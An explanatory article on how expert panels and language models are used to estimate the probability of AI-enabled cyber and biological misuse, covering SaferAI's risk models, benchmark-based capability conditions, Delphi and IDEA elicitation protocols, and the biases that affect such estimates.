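# Expert and language-model probability estimates for AI-enabled misuse: how they are elicited and compared

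## What is estimated, and why experts are asked

Estimates of AI-enabled misuse are numerical answers to questions such as how likely a criminal group is to produce working malware if it has an AI system of a stated ability. Researchers can't look up the answer, and they can't run the experiment because it would require giving the system to real criminals. Instead, they ask experts, using a fixed procedure that records both their estimates and how unsure they are. This is usually called expert elicitation. Nuclear engineers have relied on it for decades, but its use on AI misuse is only a few years old. Since 2025, researchers have also put the same questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

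The malware question comes from a pilot study by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without an AI system's help. Professional forecasters had estimated this figure, the baseline, in separate work. The experts then read about a task from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles for testing AI systems, and had to assume that it was the hardest one the group's AI system could solve. This kind of assumption is a capability condition, and the uplift is the change an expert makes to the 25% because of it.

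An uplift "of 5%" on a baseline of 25% could mean a new probability of 30% (five percentage points more) or 26.25% (a twentieth more). Anyone comparing two sets of estimates has to know which meaning each set uses.

### From one step to a risk

An attacker who has malware must still do several things before it harms anyone. In the scenario that the SaferAI experts read, the group sends deceptive messages tailored to particular employees of a large US company, gets into its systems, installs the malware, spreads through the network until it has administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. A sequence like this is a misuse pathway, and each thing the attacker must accomplish in it is a step.

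Murray and colleagues describe their pathway with six components. Three are probability factors, which lie between 0 and 1: the chance that the group gets in, the chance that its malware works, and the chance that it achieves its aims once inside. Each of these assumes success at the steps before it, so the 25% applies only to a group that has already got in. The remaining three are quantity factors, with no natural upper limit: how many groups try this kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, and how much damage a successful attack does. Together with the rules for combining them, the six make up a risk model. (The word "model" here has nothing to do with AI systems.)

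The rule for combining them is, at bottom, a multiplication. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three terms:

risk = frequency × probability of success × harm

Frequency is how often someone attempts the pathway, and probability is the chance that an attempt completes every step. In an invented example, ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, or 200 in total. If the three steps have probabilities of 20%, 25% (the malware step) and 40%, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so on average four attacks a year succeed. If each successful attack causes $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. An AI system that raised the probability of the malware step from 25% to 30% would increase expected damage to $24 million. If the system instead left that probability unchanged but let each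 group make twice as many attempts, expected damage would be $40 million.

Raising the malware step's chance of success can multiply this risk by at most four, because a probability cannot exceed one, whereas the number of attempts has no such ceiling. Even a careful answer to the malware question therefore settles a fairly small part of the risk. This is presumably also why Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, expect a search for the most influential disagreements between experts to lead first to the quantities.

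### What tests of AI systems leave out

AI developers test their systems heavily, but the tests measure capability, which is only one of the things that risk depends on. When OpenAI released its o1 system, it published many separate measurements of the system's abilities in biology but, as Murray and colleagues point out, did not translate any of them into real-world risk. Developers' safety frameworks likewise set thresholds for what a system can do, but not for how much harm to expect. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

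A capable AI system helps a criminal only if the criminal can access the capability, either by talking the system out of its safeguards or by having a copy to run. Test scores don't measure this access, and the SaferAI pilot deliberately had its experts assume it. Their estimates therefore need to be corrected for the chance of getting access before they describe real-world risk. If the experts say 40% given access, and a group has an even chance of getting access, then its overall chance is 32.5%, because half the time it remains at the 25% baseline.

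Cybench scores also don't account for defences. Each puzzle is designed to have a solution, and nobody defends it while the contestant works. Its difficulty rating is the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. A real company has staff who watch the network, and some of its protective measures will work however capable the attacker's software is. A good AI system may also lead less skilled people to attempt attacks, or let the same people attempt them more often, and a puzzle score measures neither effect. It also doesn't measure damage, which depends on who the victim is and what it can pay.

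Taken literally, a score overstates the danger because the puzzle has no defenders. But it might also understate the danger, since a system that can solve a hard puzzle can probably do much that the puzzle didn't require. The SaferAI method encourages experts to reason about those broader abilities.

Uplift studies compare how people perform a task with and without an AI system's help, and in red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. Both address real harm more directly than a collection of puzzles does. But Murray and colleagues object that these methods are expensive and specific to one AI system, and that their results go out of date as soon as better systems appear. In 2025, they also judged that reports of real incidents involving AI were still too scarce for statistics. They would like measurement to gradually replace judgement, but for now experts have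 to estimate what a test score implies about harm.

Experts have more evidence to work from in some fields than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks with biological attacks. A panel estimating cyberattack risk can consult decades of breach reports and catalogues of known software flaws. No comparable record exists for biological attacks, so a biology panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened.

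### Forecasts that resolve and rates that never do

If someone asked in January 2026 whether any cyberattack that year would cause losses above $1 billion, the answer will be a clear yes or no by early 2027, though people may argue about how to count the losses. Forecasters say that such a question "resolves", and once it has, it is easy to see whose probability was closer.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes quantities like the one in the malware question as conditional rates, meaning the success rate of a defined attacker using a defined AI system against defined defences. Changing any of these assumptions creates a new rate to estimate. No event ever resolves the question, because a single success or failure is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

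Even ten real attempts would be consistent with a wide range of success rates. Suppose ten identical groups made the attempt under exactly the stated conditions and four succeeded. That result would have a probability of about 15% if the true success rate were 25%, and about 11% if it were 60%. With a baseline of 25%, ten trials would therefore hardly distinguish an AI system that adds nothing from one that more than doubles the success rate. Even ten such trials are unavailable, because real attackers differ from one another and their targets change. The AI system in the question also may not match any that exists, since it is assumed to solve everything up to a certain puzzle and not much beyond it.

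The normal way to judge an estimator is by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster answers "20%" to fifty separate questions and about ten of the events occur, she is well calibrated. If twenty-five occur, her "20%" has in practice meant 50%, and her future numbers need adjusting. Good calibration doesn't show that she can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since she could have answered 20% to all fifty questions knowing only the average. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and conditional rates supply none. Researchers therefore use proxy questions, which resemble the real ones but have answers that can be checked, and hope that skill on the proxies carries over to the real questions.

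The estimates can still be checked against real-world data, though less directly. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model implies AI has raised yearly cyber damage tenfold, but the yearly damage figures show no change, something in the model is wrong. They add that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on estimates of that risk. Checks like these test only the final figure, which is the product of the estimates for each step. They can show that the final figure is wrong without showing which step caused the error, and they can miss errors that cancel out.

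### Bombs and reactors

The difficulty is older than AI. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) sorts the information that reaches decision-makers into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, the broad area in between, which is what experts supply when the data run out. Norman Dalkey, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought analysts had decent methods for handling knowledge but almost none for opinion. He also acknowledged that any opinion has a reasonable probability of being false.

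RAND's own answer was the Delphi method, in which experts reply separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the first study, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and about 360. The work was secret for a decade, and the first journal account of it was Dalkey and Helmer (1963), *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

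Nobody could tell whether the seven experts had moved towards the truth or only towards each other, and Dalkey knew this. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) reported that on questions with checkable answers, the group's median answer moved in the right direction more often than not. Where answers could not be checked, Dalkey could report only that opinions converged. Every study of AI misuse that relies on a panel has the same limitation.

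The practice became routine in nuclear safety. In 1975 US regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, an early attempt to calculate the risk from nuclear power plants, and a review committee criticised it. The next large assessment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five American plants and is generally known as NUREG-1150. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* traces the assessment's more formal procedure to the criticism of the earlier study. NUREG-1150 calculated risk much as the AI studies do now, by multiplying the frequency of each kind of accident by its consequences and adding up the results.

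The reason for asking experts was also the same. Hardly anyone had observed a reactor core melting through its vessel, so there was little or no experience to draw on for many of the quantities in the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a quantity to a formal panel only if it was very uncertain, mattered to the final risk, and had no widely accepted data. The experts practised beforehand on general-knowledge questions with known answers, an early use of proxy questions. The final report also warned readers to be careful with any risk at or below one in ten million per reactor per year, because at that level events the analysts had not considered could matter more than the ones they had. The same caution surely applies to misuse pathways, where an attacker can look for a route that the analysts did not consider.

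### Why language models came in

Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. They also say that NUREG-1150 involved several hundred experts. Its summary report lists seven panels of three to ten people, or at most 70 places, so the larger number presumably includes staff and outside specialists who worked on the less important quantities. A regulator could justify such an effort for nuclear plants that would run for decades. But AI systems change within months, so a finished study soon goes out of date, and few sponsors will pay to repeat it.

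The number of questions also grows quickly. A full risk model of a cyberattack can have tens of factors, and in Murray and colleagues' method, experts estimate most of them at about five levels of AI ability. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Finding enough participants was difficult even for the pilot study, which covered a single step and lasted two hours. SaferAI invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question.

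Suitable experts are hard to find because few people understand both AI and the kind of attack in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants raised the same problem and discussed superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, as a partial substitute. But it is unclear whether a generalist can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one technical step of a cyberattack.

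Language models seemed like another solution. They have been trained on much of the technical literature on both sides, they answer in minutes, and a researcher can ask them the same question again whenever the evidence or assumptions change. In such a study, an AI system is both the hypothetical tool in the attacker's hands and the respondent that estimates how much that tool would help. The workshop participants found early results promising. Lorenz and Fritz, who propose replacing the whole panel with language models, acknowledge that these systems can produce confident estimates with little basis and that their training does not explicitly teach them to reason about probabilities.

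## Turning a misuse pathway into questions

Before people or language models can estimate probabilities, someone has to write questions that mean the same thing to everyone who answers them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws pathways as flowcharts that run from an AI system's abilities to the resulting harm. Even without numbers, these flowcharts help to find points where a safeguard could break the chain. Adding probabilities takes more care, because two experts who picture different attackers will give different numbers even if they agree about everything else.

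SaferAI published a detailed procedure for turning a misuse pathway into questions in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe it in the methodology paper, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Choosing an attack and its steps

The procedure starts by listing possible attackers, targets and types of attack. Attackers are graded on a RAND scale from OC1 (a hobbyist) to OC5 (the most capable state agencies). Targets come from government lists of critical sectors such as energy and health care, and types of attack come from an analysis of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Five levels of attacker, sixteen sectors and seven types of attack make 560 combinations, which is far too many to estimate.

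Murray and colleagues dropped combinations that rarely occur or make little sense, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. Nine scenarios remained, including two pairs that differ mainly in the size of the victim, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets. Choosing scenarios partly by past frequency favours attacks that already happen. They accept this because they look only about a year ahead, but it means that no question covers a wholly new kind of attack.

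In one of the nine, a criminal group from the middle of RAND's scale breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Murray and colleagues divide such an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They count a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack.

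Gathering information about the victim, for example, sometimes gets a fixed probability of 100%. A group that can't do it never launches the attack, so its failure is already counted in the lower number of attempts. Hiding from defenders is sometimes left out too, because an attacker caught while stealing passwords has already failed at that step, and a separate question would count the same failure twice.

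How finely to divide a step is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can give a number for each part, but they stop where further splitting would mean guessing at the attacker's methods. Outsiders seldom know how a state agency will get into a network, so for the most capable attackers the question is only whether they get in.

The resulting steps are cruder than real attacks. Each step can only succeed or fail, but an expert who reviewed a ransomware scenario remarked that stealing about 60% of the intended data is often enough for extortion. If attackers repeat a step, such as moving from one machine to the next, a single probability covers all the repetitions, even though the second move is probably easier than the first.

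### Success given success

The probabilities of the steps combine by the ordinary product rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

This is exact for any list of steps that must all succeed. The experts get a simpler version, which tells them only that the previous step succeeded. That version is exact if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. Attackers can reorder or repeat ATT&CK's tactics, so it is an approximation here, but it probably does little harm as long as the experts take the question to mean that the attack is still going.

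Ignoring the "given" can change the answer a lot. In an invented example, half of all groups are skilled and succeed at any step 80% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 20% of the time. The average chance at each step across all groups is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance of passing two steps. But the groups that pass the first step are mostly skilled, so their chance at the second is 68%, and the chance of passing both is 34%.

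Suppose an AI system raises unskilled groups' chance of passing the first step to 80% and changes nothing else. The chance of passing both steps rises to 40%. But the chance of passing the second step, given that a group passed the first, falls from 68% to 50% because more unskilled groups reach it. An expert who assumes that AI can only raise each probability will get the second step wrong.

The same problem arises in biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled an AI system that helps would-be attackers with both laboratory work and planning. But he left their chance of carrying out the plan unchanged, reasoning that the lower ability of the extra people who would now reach that stage would roughly cancel out the help with planning.

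### Alternative routes

Attackers often have more than one way to complete a step, such as getting into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. Murray and colleagues use three rules to combine the separate probabilities of a step's parts, written p₁, p₂ and so on.

AND applies when the attacker needs every part:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR applies when any one part is enough and the attacker can try them all:

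P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

CHOICE applies when any one part is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim. Murray and colleagues define this rule in words. The natural formula is a weighted average, where each w is the share of attackers who pick that route and the shares add up to 1:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If two parts have chances of 30% and 20%, AND gives 6%, OR gives 44%, and CHOICE gives 25% if attackers split evenly. The organisers' decision about which rule fits can therefore matter more than the experts' estimates for the parts. Under CHOICE, AI can also change how attackers split. If AI raises the 20% route to 60%, an even split gives 45%, but sensible attackers would all switch to the better route, which gives 60%.

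The OR formula also assumes that the routes fail independently, but the same alert security team may stop both. If the weaker route works only when the stronger one does, it adds nothing, and the answer is 30%, not 44%. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the attacker's chances, while leaving out routes understates them. Risk analysts usually allow for unlisted routes with a small extra probability called a leak term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity.

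### "The hardest task the AI can solve"

An attack without AI would require all of this. To bring AI into the questions, the organisers add a capability condition like the one in the malware question, then ask again with a harder task.

The question in the pilot study did not define "can solve". Participants asked whether the system solved the task once or consistently, and at the first attempt or after several. They also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how well the criminals could use a language model and how much time they had. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions, and they discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

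The December version is stricter about the imagined system, which solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks as well, and usually fails or makes mistakes on anything harder. The description of the target sets the level of defence. The baseline, at the bottom of the same scale, is a world in which attackers use no AI, or only AI that can't solve the easiest of the chosen tasks.

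As in the pilot, the experts assume that the attackers have full access to the system and that all of them use it. Real criminals will adopt a new tool unevenly, so the answers are closer to a worst case for a given level of ability than to what would happen in the months after a system's release.

The main advantage of asking about a hypothetical AI system is that the estimates remain useful when new systems are released. Once experts have given estimates for several tasks, anyone can use a new system's test score to place it on the scale and find the matching estimates. Murray and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles, by treating one particular puzzle as the hardest it could solve.

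Real systems don't have a sharp difficulty cutoff between the puzzles they solve and those they don't. When the US and UK government institutes tested five systems in late 2024, each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes. The systems also occasionally solved some harder puzzles.

### Choosing and ranking the tasks

The scale needs a suitable benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for AI systems. Murray and colleagues looked for benchmarks that researchers already trust, that resemble real attacks and that the best systems are far from completing. They also wanted fixed scoring, because scores assigned by another AI system change when somebody updates that system. They chose two of more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench contains the hacking puzzles used in the pilot. BountyBench contains 40 real flaws that companies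 paid people for reporting, and a system must detect, exploit or repair each one.

Each factor in the risk model then uses whichever benchmark fits it better, generally Cybench for cryptography or inventive use of tools and BountyBench for exploiting flaws in working systems.

The requirement that a benchmark still have room for higher scores is hard to meet for long. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55% the following year. Once a system solves every puzzle, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a better one.

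Asking about the "hardest" task also requires ranking tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues use first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a task. This measure is noisy because some tasks take long only because they are tedious, and others because they depend on an obscure piece of knowledge, which a language model may well have. The fastest team may also not be typical of other people.

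BountyBench has no such measure, and reward size does not track difficulty well. So Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, by scoring each task's difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each item points for its place on every list and adds them up. Suppose that on each list of three tasks, the easiest gets 0 points, the middle one 1 and the hardest 2. If the lists read ABC, ABC, ACB and BAC from easiest to hardest, A has 1 point, B has 4 and C has 7, so the merged order is ABC. A cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks separately as a check.

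A Borda count gives only the order of the tasks, so neighbouring tasks may be almost equally hard or differ greatly in difficulty. This matters if someone later draws a smooth curve through the experts' answers.

Forty tasks are too many for any expert to answer for, so the organisers pick about five. They choose tasks at even intervals along the ranking and swap one for a neighbour if that adds a skill the others don't cover. The pilot's five puzzles all had to involve attack rather than defence, and their first solve times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, so with five tasks an expert must give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. To reduce this work, the organisers skip any probability whose baseline is already 85% or more, since AI can't raise it much.

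Presenting the tasks in order of difficulty may also affect the answers. Some pilot participants, who saw them from easiest to hardest, said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. If estimates rise with AI ability, the order of the tasks may be part of the reason.

### What a puzzle can't tell the expert

Neither benchmark tests social skills. But in one of the nine scenarios an amateur defrauds companies by email, and an AI system would presumably help most by writing persuasively. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for this, so the experts have to use the system's hacking ability to infer how well it can deceive people.

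Answering one of these questions therefore requires two guesses, one about what else a system that solves this puzzle can do and one about what criminals would achieve with it. If two experts answer 30% and 60%, only their written reasons can show which guess they disagree on. Specifying a level on two benchmarks at once would describe the imaginary system more precisely, but five levels on each would make 25 combinations for every factor.

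### Conditions from laboratories and populations

Studies of biological risk have tried conditions closer to what people can do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues based their conditions on a real trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. Forecasters had to suppose that somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer systems and got a stated result, such as 25% of the people with AI completing the core tasks, compared with 5% of the others. They then estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

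A result like this reflects the difficulty novices have using AI, which a puzzle score leaves out. But it covers only part of the pathway; for example, the organisers supplied the materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could have obtained them.

The condition that AI helped novices greatly in a 2026 trial is also evidence of faster AI progress in general, so a forecaster who learns of it should expect the systems of 2028 to be better still. If her estimate of the 2028 risk rises, only part of the rise reflects the skill that the trial measured.

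Righetti's main condition is that a trial finds that AI causes a ten-percentage-point increase, for instance from 1% to 11%, in the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. Because this is a share of a population, it can be used directly in a risk model. Righetti estimates that about 20 million such graduates worldwide have the necessary resources, so a ten-point increase would mean about two million more people with the laboratory skill, before subtracting those whom the authorities would stop.

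The condition sets only one number, so Righetti had to judge how the others would change with it. He doubled the estimated success rate of people with laboratory doctorates. He also doubled the estimated share of graduates who would try in a given year, because people may be more willing to attempt something that AI has made feasible.

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of the final outcome on the condition that AI reaches a given test score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under several assumptions about AI. One was that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and they estimated the risk directly from that result, without intermediate steps.

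### Many small questions or one large one

Researchers disagree about whether dividing a pathway into steps is worth the effort. Murray and colleagues argue that a narrow question is easier to answer well, because the expert doesn't have to hold a whole attack in mind, and can be paired with a test of the relevant skill. Estimates for each step also show where the risk comes from. A company that knows only its expected yearly loss can't tell which stage of an attack to guard. When new evidence about one step arrives, the organisers can replace that estimate and keep the rest.

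Small questions are also easier to check. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. For one step, the team's own estimate was 50%, the false one was 85%, and he suggested 60%. But this was only one expert, and he knew in advance that some values might be false. The same exercise would be hard to run on a single figure for total damage.

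Murray and colleagues also see drawbacks to splitting a question into steps. Someone who estimates whether a state agency will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such agencies succeed. Splitting the question forces her to consider particular methods, and the list of methods will miss some. Experts may also imagine a different attack at each step, so that the product of their answers corresponds to no attack that could happen.

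Critics of decomposition would show experts the actual AI system, with everything known about it, and ask how much damage to expect in a year. They argue that a benchmark score is a poor summary of a new system, and that the largest uncertainties may lie outside the steps. More people will launch attacks if they become profitable, companies will spend more on defence if losses mount, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and repair their own flaws before attackers exploit them. An expert who estimates the total can weigh all of this, whereas a fixed multiplication includes only the factors its designers chose.

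The objection is a serious one, because some of these effects are large. Murray and colleagues concede that they don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it, although they would expect one. Righetti's model shows how much such a link can matter. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to attack, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

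Errors also multiply across steps. Random errors partly cancel when there are many steps, but errors in the same direction do not. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success, its overall chance is 2.8%. If experts slightly overestimate each step at 77%, the result is 7.3%, more than two and a half times as high.

Defenders of small questions note that experts agree on them more easily. Critics respond that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about something that nobody asked them, and multiplying the agreed numbers hides it. The defenders reply that experts who differ over a total may be picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions prevent this. Both explanations can be right, and the only way to find out in a given case is to ask the same people for the steps and the total.

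Righetti came close to doing that. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave ranges for every parameter of his model. An online calculator showed them the result of combining their ranges, and they then gave "all things considered" estimates, which could differ from it. Several people departed from the calculated result, but overall the model approximated their final estimates well. That agreement is weak evidence for decomposition, because the participants had just seen the calculated figure and had also read a draft with Righetti's estimates.

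In some older research on other subjects, splitting a judgement into parts improved it, but this may not hold for attackers who adapt. A fair test would divide a panel at random and ask one half about the steps and the other half only about the outcome, using an attack whose yearly damage is on record but unknown to the panel. Some kinds of cybercrime have good enough records for this test, but there are none for man-made epidemics.

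## Running a panel of experts

No single profession covers AI misuse, so the organisers need several kinds of panellist. Cybersecurity specialists know how criminal groups work and what usually stops them. AI specialists can better judge what else a system can do if it solves a given puzzle. Superforecasters may know little about either subject, but they have practice in turning patchy evidence into probabilities.

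Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, argue that a good estimator must know the subject, apply it in unfamiliar circumstances, and express that knowledge and its limits in numbers. Few people can do all of this for AI misuse, so SaferAI had people who knew cybersecurity give the estimates, while superforecasters ran the discussion and questioned the reasons behind the estimates. Murray and colleagues expect that suitable people may be even scarcer for biological attacks, because biology has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does.

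### Who takes part

Credentials are a poor guide to who will estimate well. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and participants' peers had not recommended the best performers. Participants named 85 men and 37 women when asked who the experts were. But when the researchers rescaled everyone's ranges so that they should contain the true value 80% of the time, the typical man's ranges did so 61% of the time and the typical woman's 81%.

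Some participants apparently did well by extending trends in past monitoring data. Someone new to malware has no such trend to extend, so subject knowledge probably matters more for malware forecasts.

A panel includes only the experts who agree to take part. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. Nobody knows how the other 34 would have answered. People who give up weeks for such a study may already think AI misuse is a serious problem, and inviting earlier participants samples the same views again. But sceptics can also be motivated to take part, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

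In a small panel, one person can change the result a lot. In one of the pilot study's discussion groups, three people first answered the question about the easiest puzzle with 25%, 25.5% and 75%, an average of about 42%. After the discussion, the person who had answered 75% changed to 30%, and the average fell to 27%. Murray and colleagues ended up with only five complete sets of usable answers.

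The reef study's results on panel size are more encouraging. Groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 people who finished the study combined. But the researchers formed those groups at random from the same volunteers, so the comparison could not reveal an error that all the volunteers shared. Self-selection produces that kind of error, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not remove it.

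### From Delphi to IDEA

In a classical Delphi study, the participants never meet. Between rounds, they see a summary that typically gives the median answer, the range of the middle half of answers and some anonymous reasons. Participants whose answers are far from the rest may have to explain them, and the rounds continue until the answers change little. Lorenz and Fritz count anonymous feedback among the method's core principles. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior analyst can disagree with a famous professor without repercussions.

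The drawback is that participants can't easily ask one another what they mean. Two experts who assume different defences may keep submitting different estimates, or one may move towards the median without learning why they disagreed.

The IDEA protocol puts a conversation between two rounds of private answers. It grew out of work for the Australian government on biosecurity, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out how to run it. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, and SaferAI's version follows them closely:

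1. Each expert studies the full risk model and the background material alone, then gives a first estimate and a written reason for every question.
2. The organisers collect the answers, look for the largest disagreements and lead a group discussion about those.
3. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and answers again in private. Nobody has to change anything.
4. The organisers combine the second answers by calculation, and the experts can comment on the result.

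IDEA differs from Delphi mainly in that it does not aim for agreement. Experts use the discussion to clarify wording, share evidence and test reasoning, and any remaining disagreement stays in the data. Hanea and Hemming's slide presentation *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* describes the protocol as a mixture of Delphi's rounds and anonymity, the facilitated discussion of consensus workshops, and a formula for combining the answers, which may weight everyone equally or favour people who did well on test questions.

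### The four-part question

IDEA asks for each quantity in four parts. For the malware step they would read roughly as follows:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible success rate?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible success rate?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true rate lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their lowest and highest estimates first so that they consider why the rate might be very low or very high before they have a best guess to anchor on. The words "realistically" and "plausible" are there to discourage the safe but useless range of 0% to 100%. Confidence below 50% would mean that an expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe, in Hemming and colleagues' experience.

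For the probability of a single event, such as a war breaking out this year, the guide drops the fourth part because people find it hard to state their confidence in a probability. The malware question can keep the fourth part because it asks for a rate across many attempts. The range should express uncertainty about the average rate, not variation between attempts. An expert who was sure that exactly a quarter of attempts succeed would give a very narrow range around 25%.

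Experts choose different confidence levels, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues converted them all to 80% by stretching or shrinking each side of the range in proportion:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (80% ÷ stated confidence)

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (80% ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose one expert gives a best guess of 40% and a range of 30% to 60%, with 60% confidence. The multiplier is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, and the range becomes 26.7% to 66.7%. A second expert gives a best guess of 35% and a range of 25% to 55%, with 100% confidence. The multiplier is 0.8, and the range becomes 27% to 51%. Both original ranges were 30 points wide, but at 80% confidence the first is 40 points wide and the second is 24.

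The conversion is crude. If the first expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the range by about half, but the formula widens it by only a third. The formula can also give impossible values, such as an upper limit of 110% when an expert gives a best guess of 70% and an upper limit of 95% with 50% confidence. The organisers then have to cut the limit back to 100%. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (2022) notes that the conversion adds noise to already noisy data.

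Experts set their own confidence level, and the researchers convert the ranges to 80% afterwards. Asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler, but Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were less overconfident with this approach. Before the second round, the experts see the converted ranges and can change any that misrepresent what they believe.

### What distorts the answers

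People who see a number before they answer tend to stay close to it, even when it is irrelevant. To limit this anchoring, the IDEA guide advises organisers to hold back background data until everyone has given a first answer. Organisers can't fully follow this advice when they ask about uplift, because experts need a stated baseline to estimate a change from. SaferAI departed further from the advice by supplying as much context as it could from the start.

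In the pilot, everyone saw the 25% baseline, and the final answers for the easiest puzzle all lay between 25.5% and 30%. This suggests anchoring, although two of the experts had written that the attackers probably had the necessary skills already, which is a good reason to stay near the baseline. In the later ransomware study, one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a value only a third of it. Organisers could measure the baseline's influence by randomly splitting a panel in half and showing each half a different baseline, though they would have to tell the participants afterwards.

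Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. In the first round of the reef study, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time typically did so only 69% of the time. Apart from the four-part question, the usual remedy is to have experts practice on questions with known answers, as in NUREG-1150, so that they learn how often their ranges miss. SaferAI gave its experts simple exercises of this kind, along with advice on forecasting.

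Experts may also defer to a senior or confident colleague, but *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Collecting first answers privately helps, because each expert records a number and a written reason before hearing anyone else's. The pilot also put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, and kept the groups small because some opinions tend to go unheard in groups of more than five.

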